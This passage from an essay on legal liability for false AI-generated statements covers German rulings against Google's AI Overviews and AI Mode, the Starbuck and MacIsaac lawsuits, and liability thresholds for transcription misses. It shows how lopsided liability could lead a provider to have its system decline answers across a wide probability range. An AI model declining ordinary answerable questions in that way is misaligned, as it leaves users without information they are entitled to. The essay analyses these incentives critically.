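The Munich court also treated harmful and neutral claims differently. Google had to show that the damaging claims were true, and failed. The publishers had to disprove the claim that they worked with a debt collection company, because that alone would not hurt their reputation. They offered no evidence, so the court did not prohibit the claim. When the meaning of one sentence was in question, the court adopted a harmful reading because it was by no means remote. An Illinois judge would have looked for a reasonable innocent reading instead, under a rule that protects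 the speaker rather than the company being described.

On 24 September 2026, a court in Aachen followed the Munich decision (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with generated text, had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor complained twice, and Google declined to act. The court noted that Google could have checked the objections with its own AI, which would have identified the statements as false.

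In the United States, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over statements by its earlier chatbot, Bard, that allegedly included false accusations of sexual assault. A Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The decision does not establish that Google is liable.

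To win a defamation suit, American public figures generally have to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and says that the chatbot's own responses included this claim. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this as a theory for proving actual malice. The judge called the theory sensational but would not reject it before either side had gathered evidence.

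The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million in February 2026. According to a Canadian Press report on CKOM, an AI Overview had falsely stated that he was a convicted sex offender, and a First Nation cancelled his concert after seeing it. MacIsaac said the claims came from articles about another man with the same surname. He has since dropped the case (Global News, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*). The notice of discontinuance was dated 29 July (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), so the suit produced no ruling on whether Google was liable.

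In the German cases, and in MacIsaac's account, the software confused one person or company with another. A provider can reduce such errors without leaning toward benign outputs, by checking whether the sources describe the same person or company. By the time of the Munich judgment, Google was showing a different overview that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, which was more useful to a worried customer than saying nothing would have been.

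### Whether misses carry the same liability

Liability for misses looks much weaker. Defamation law covers false statements that damage someone's reputation, and turning a threat into a greeting usually doesn't do that. There seems to be no ruling on a miss comparable to the German decisions. A victim could sue on other grounds, for example negligence or product liability. MacIsaac also argued in his suit that the overview was defectively designed, and the family of someone whose plea for help disappeared in translation might make a similar argument. They would have to discover the error and then show that a correct translation would have led someone to help.

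This difference can distort a provider's choices. Suppose someone asks a search engine whether a carer has a conviction for abuse. If a false accusation and a missed conviction would each do 10 units of harm, the system should report a conviction when its probability is above 0.5. But if the provider expects to pay for half of the harm from false accusations and 1% of the harm from misses, a false accusation costs it 5 units and a miss costs it 0.1. Its threshold for reporting a conviction is then 5 / 5.1, or about 0.98, which would be right only if a false accusation were 50 times as harmful as a miss.

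The provider may prefer not to answer. If declining costs it 0.05 in lost business, it will decline whenever the probability is between 0.5 and 0.99. It could even withdraw the product. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) suggests that Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany if higher courts uphold the Munich ruling, but that chatbot companies have no such option because generated answers are their whole service.

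Weakening the protection against false accusations would be a poor remedy, because people like the doctor in Aachen would lose it. Customers can instead make misses more expensive for the provider. A dispatch centre could audit a random sample of recordings and charge its supplier for each threat missing from the transcript. If the audit catches one in every 20 misses, the charge would have to be 20 times the harm of a miss for the supplier to bear the full expected cost. Few suppliers would accept that when a miss can be fatal, so a centre may do better to set a minimum detection rate for threats and a limit on false ones. It could then end the contract if the supplier fails to meet either.
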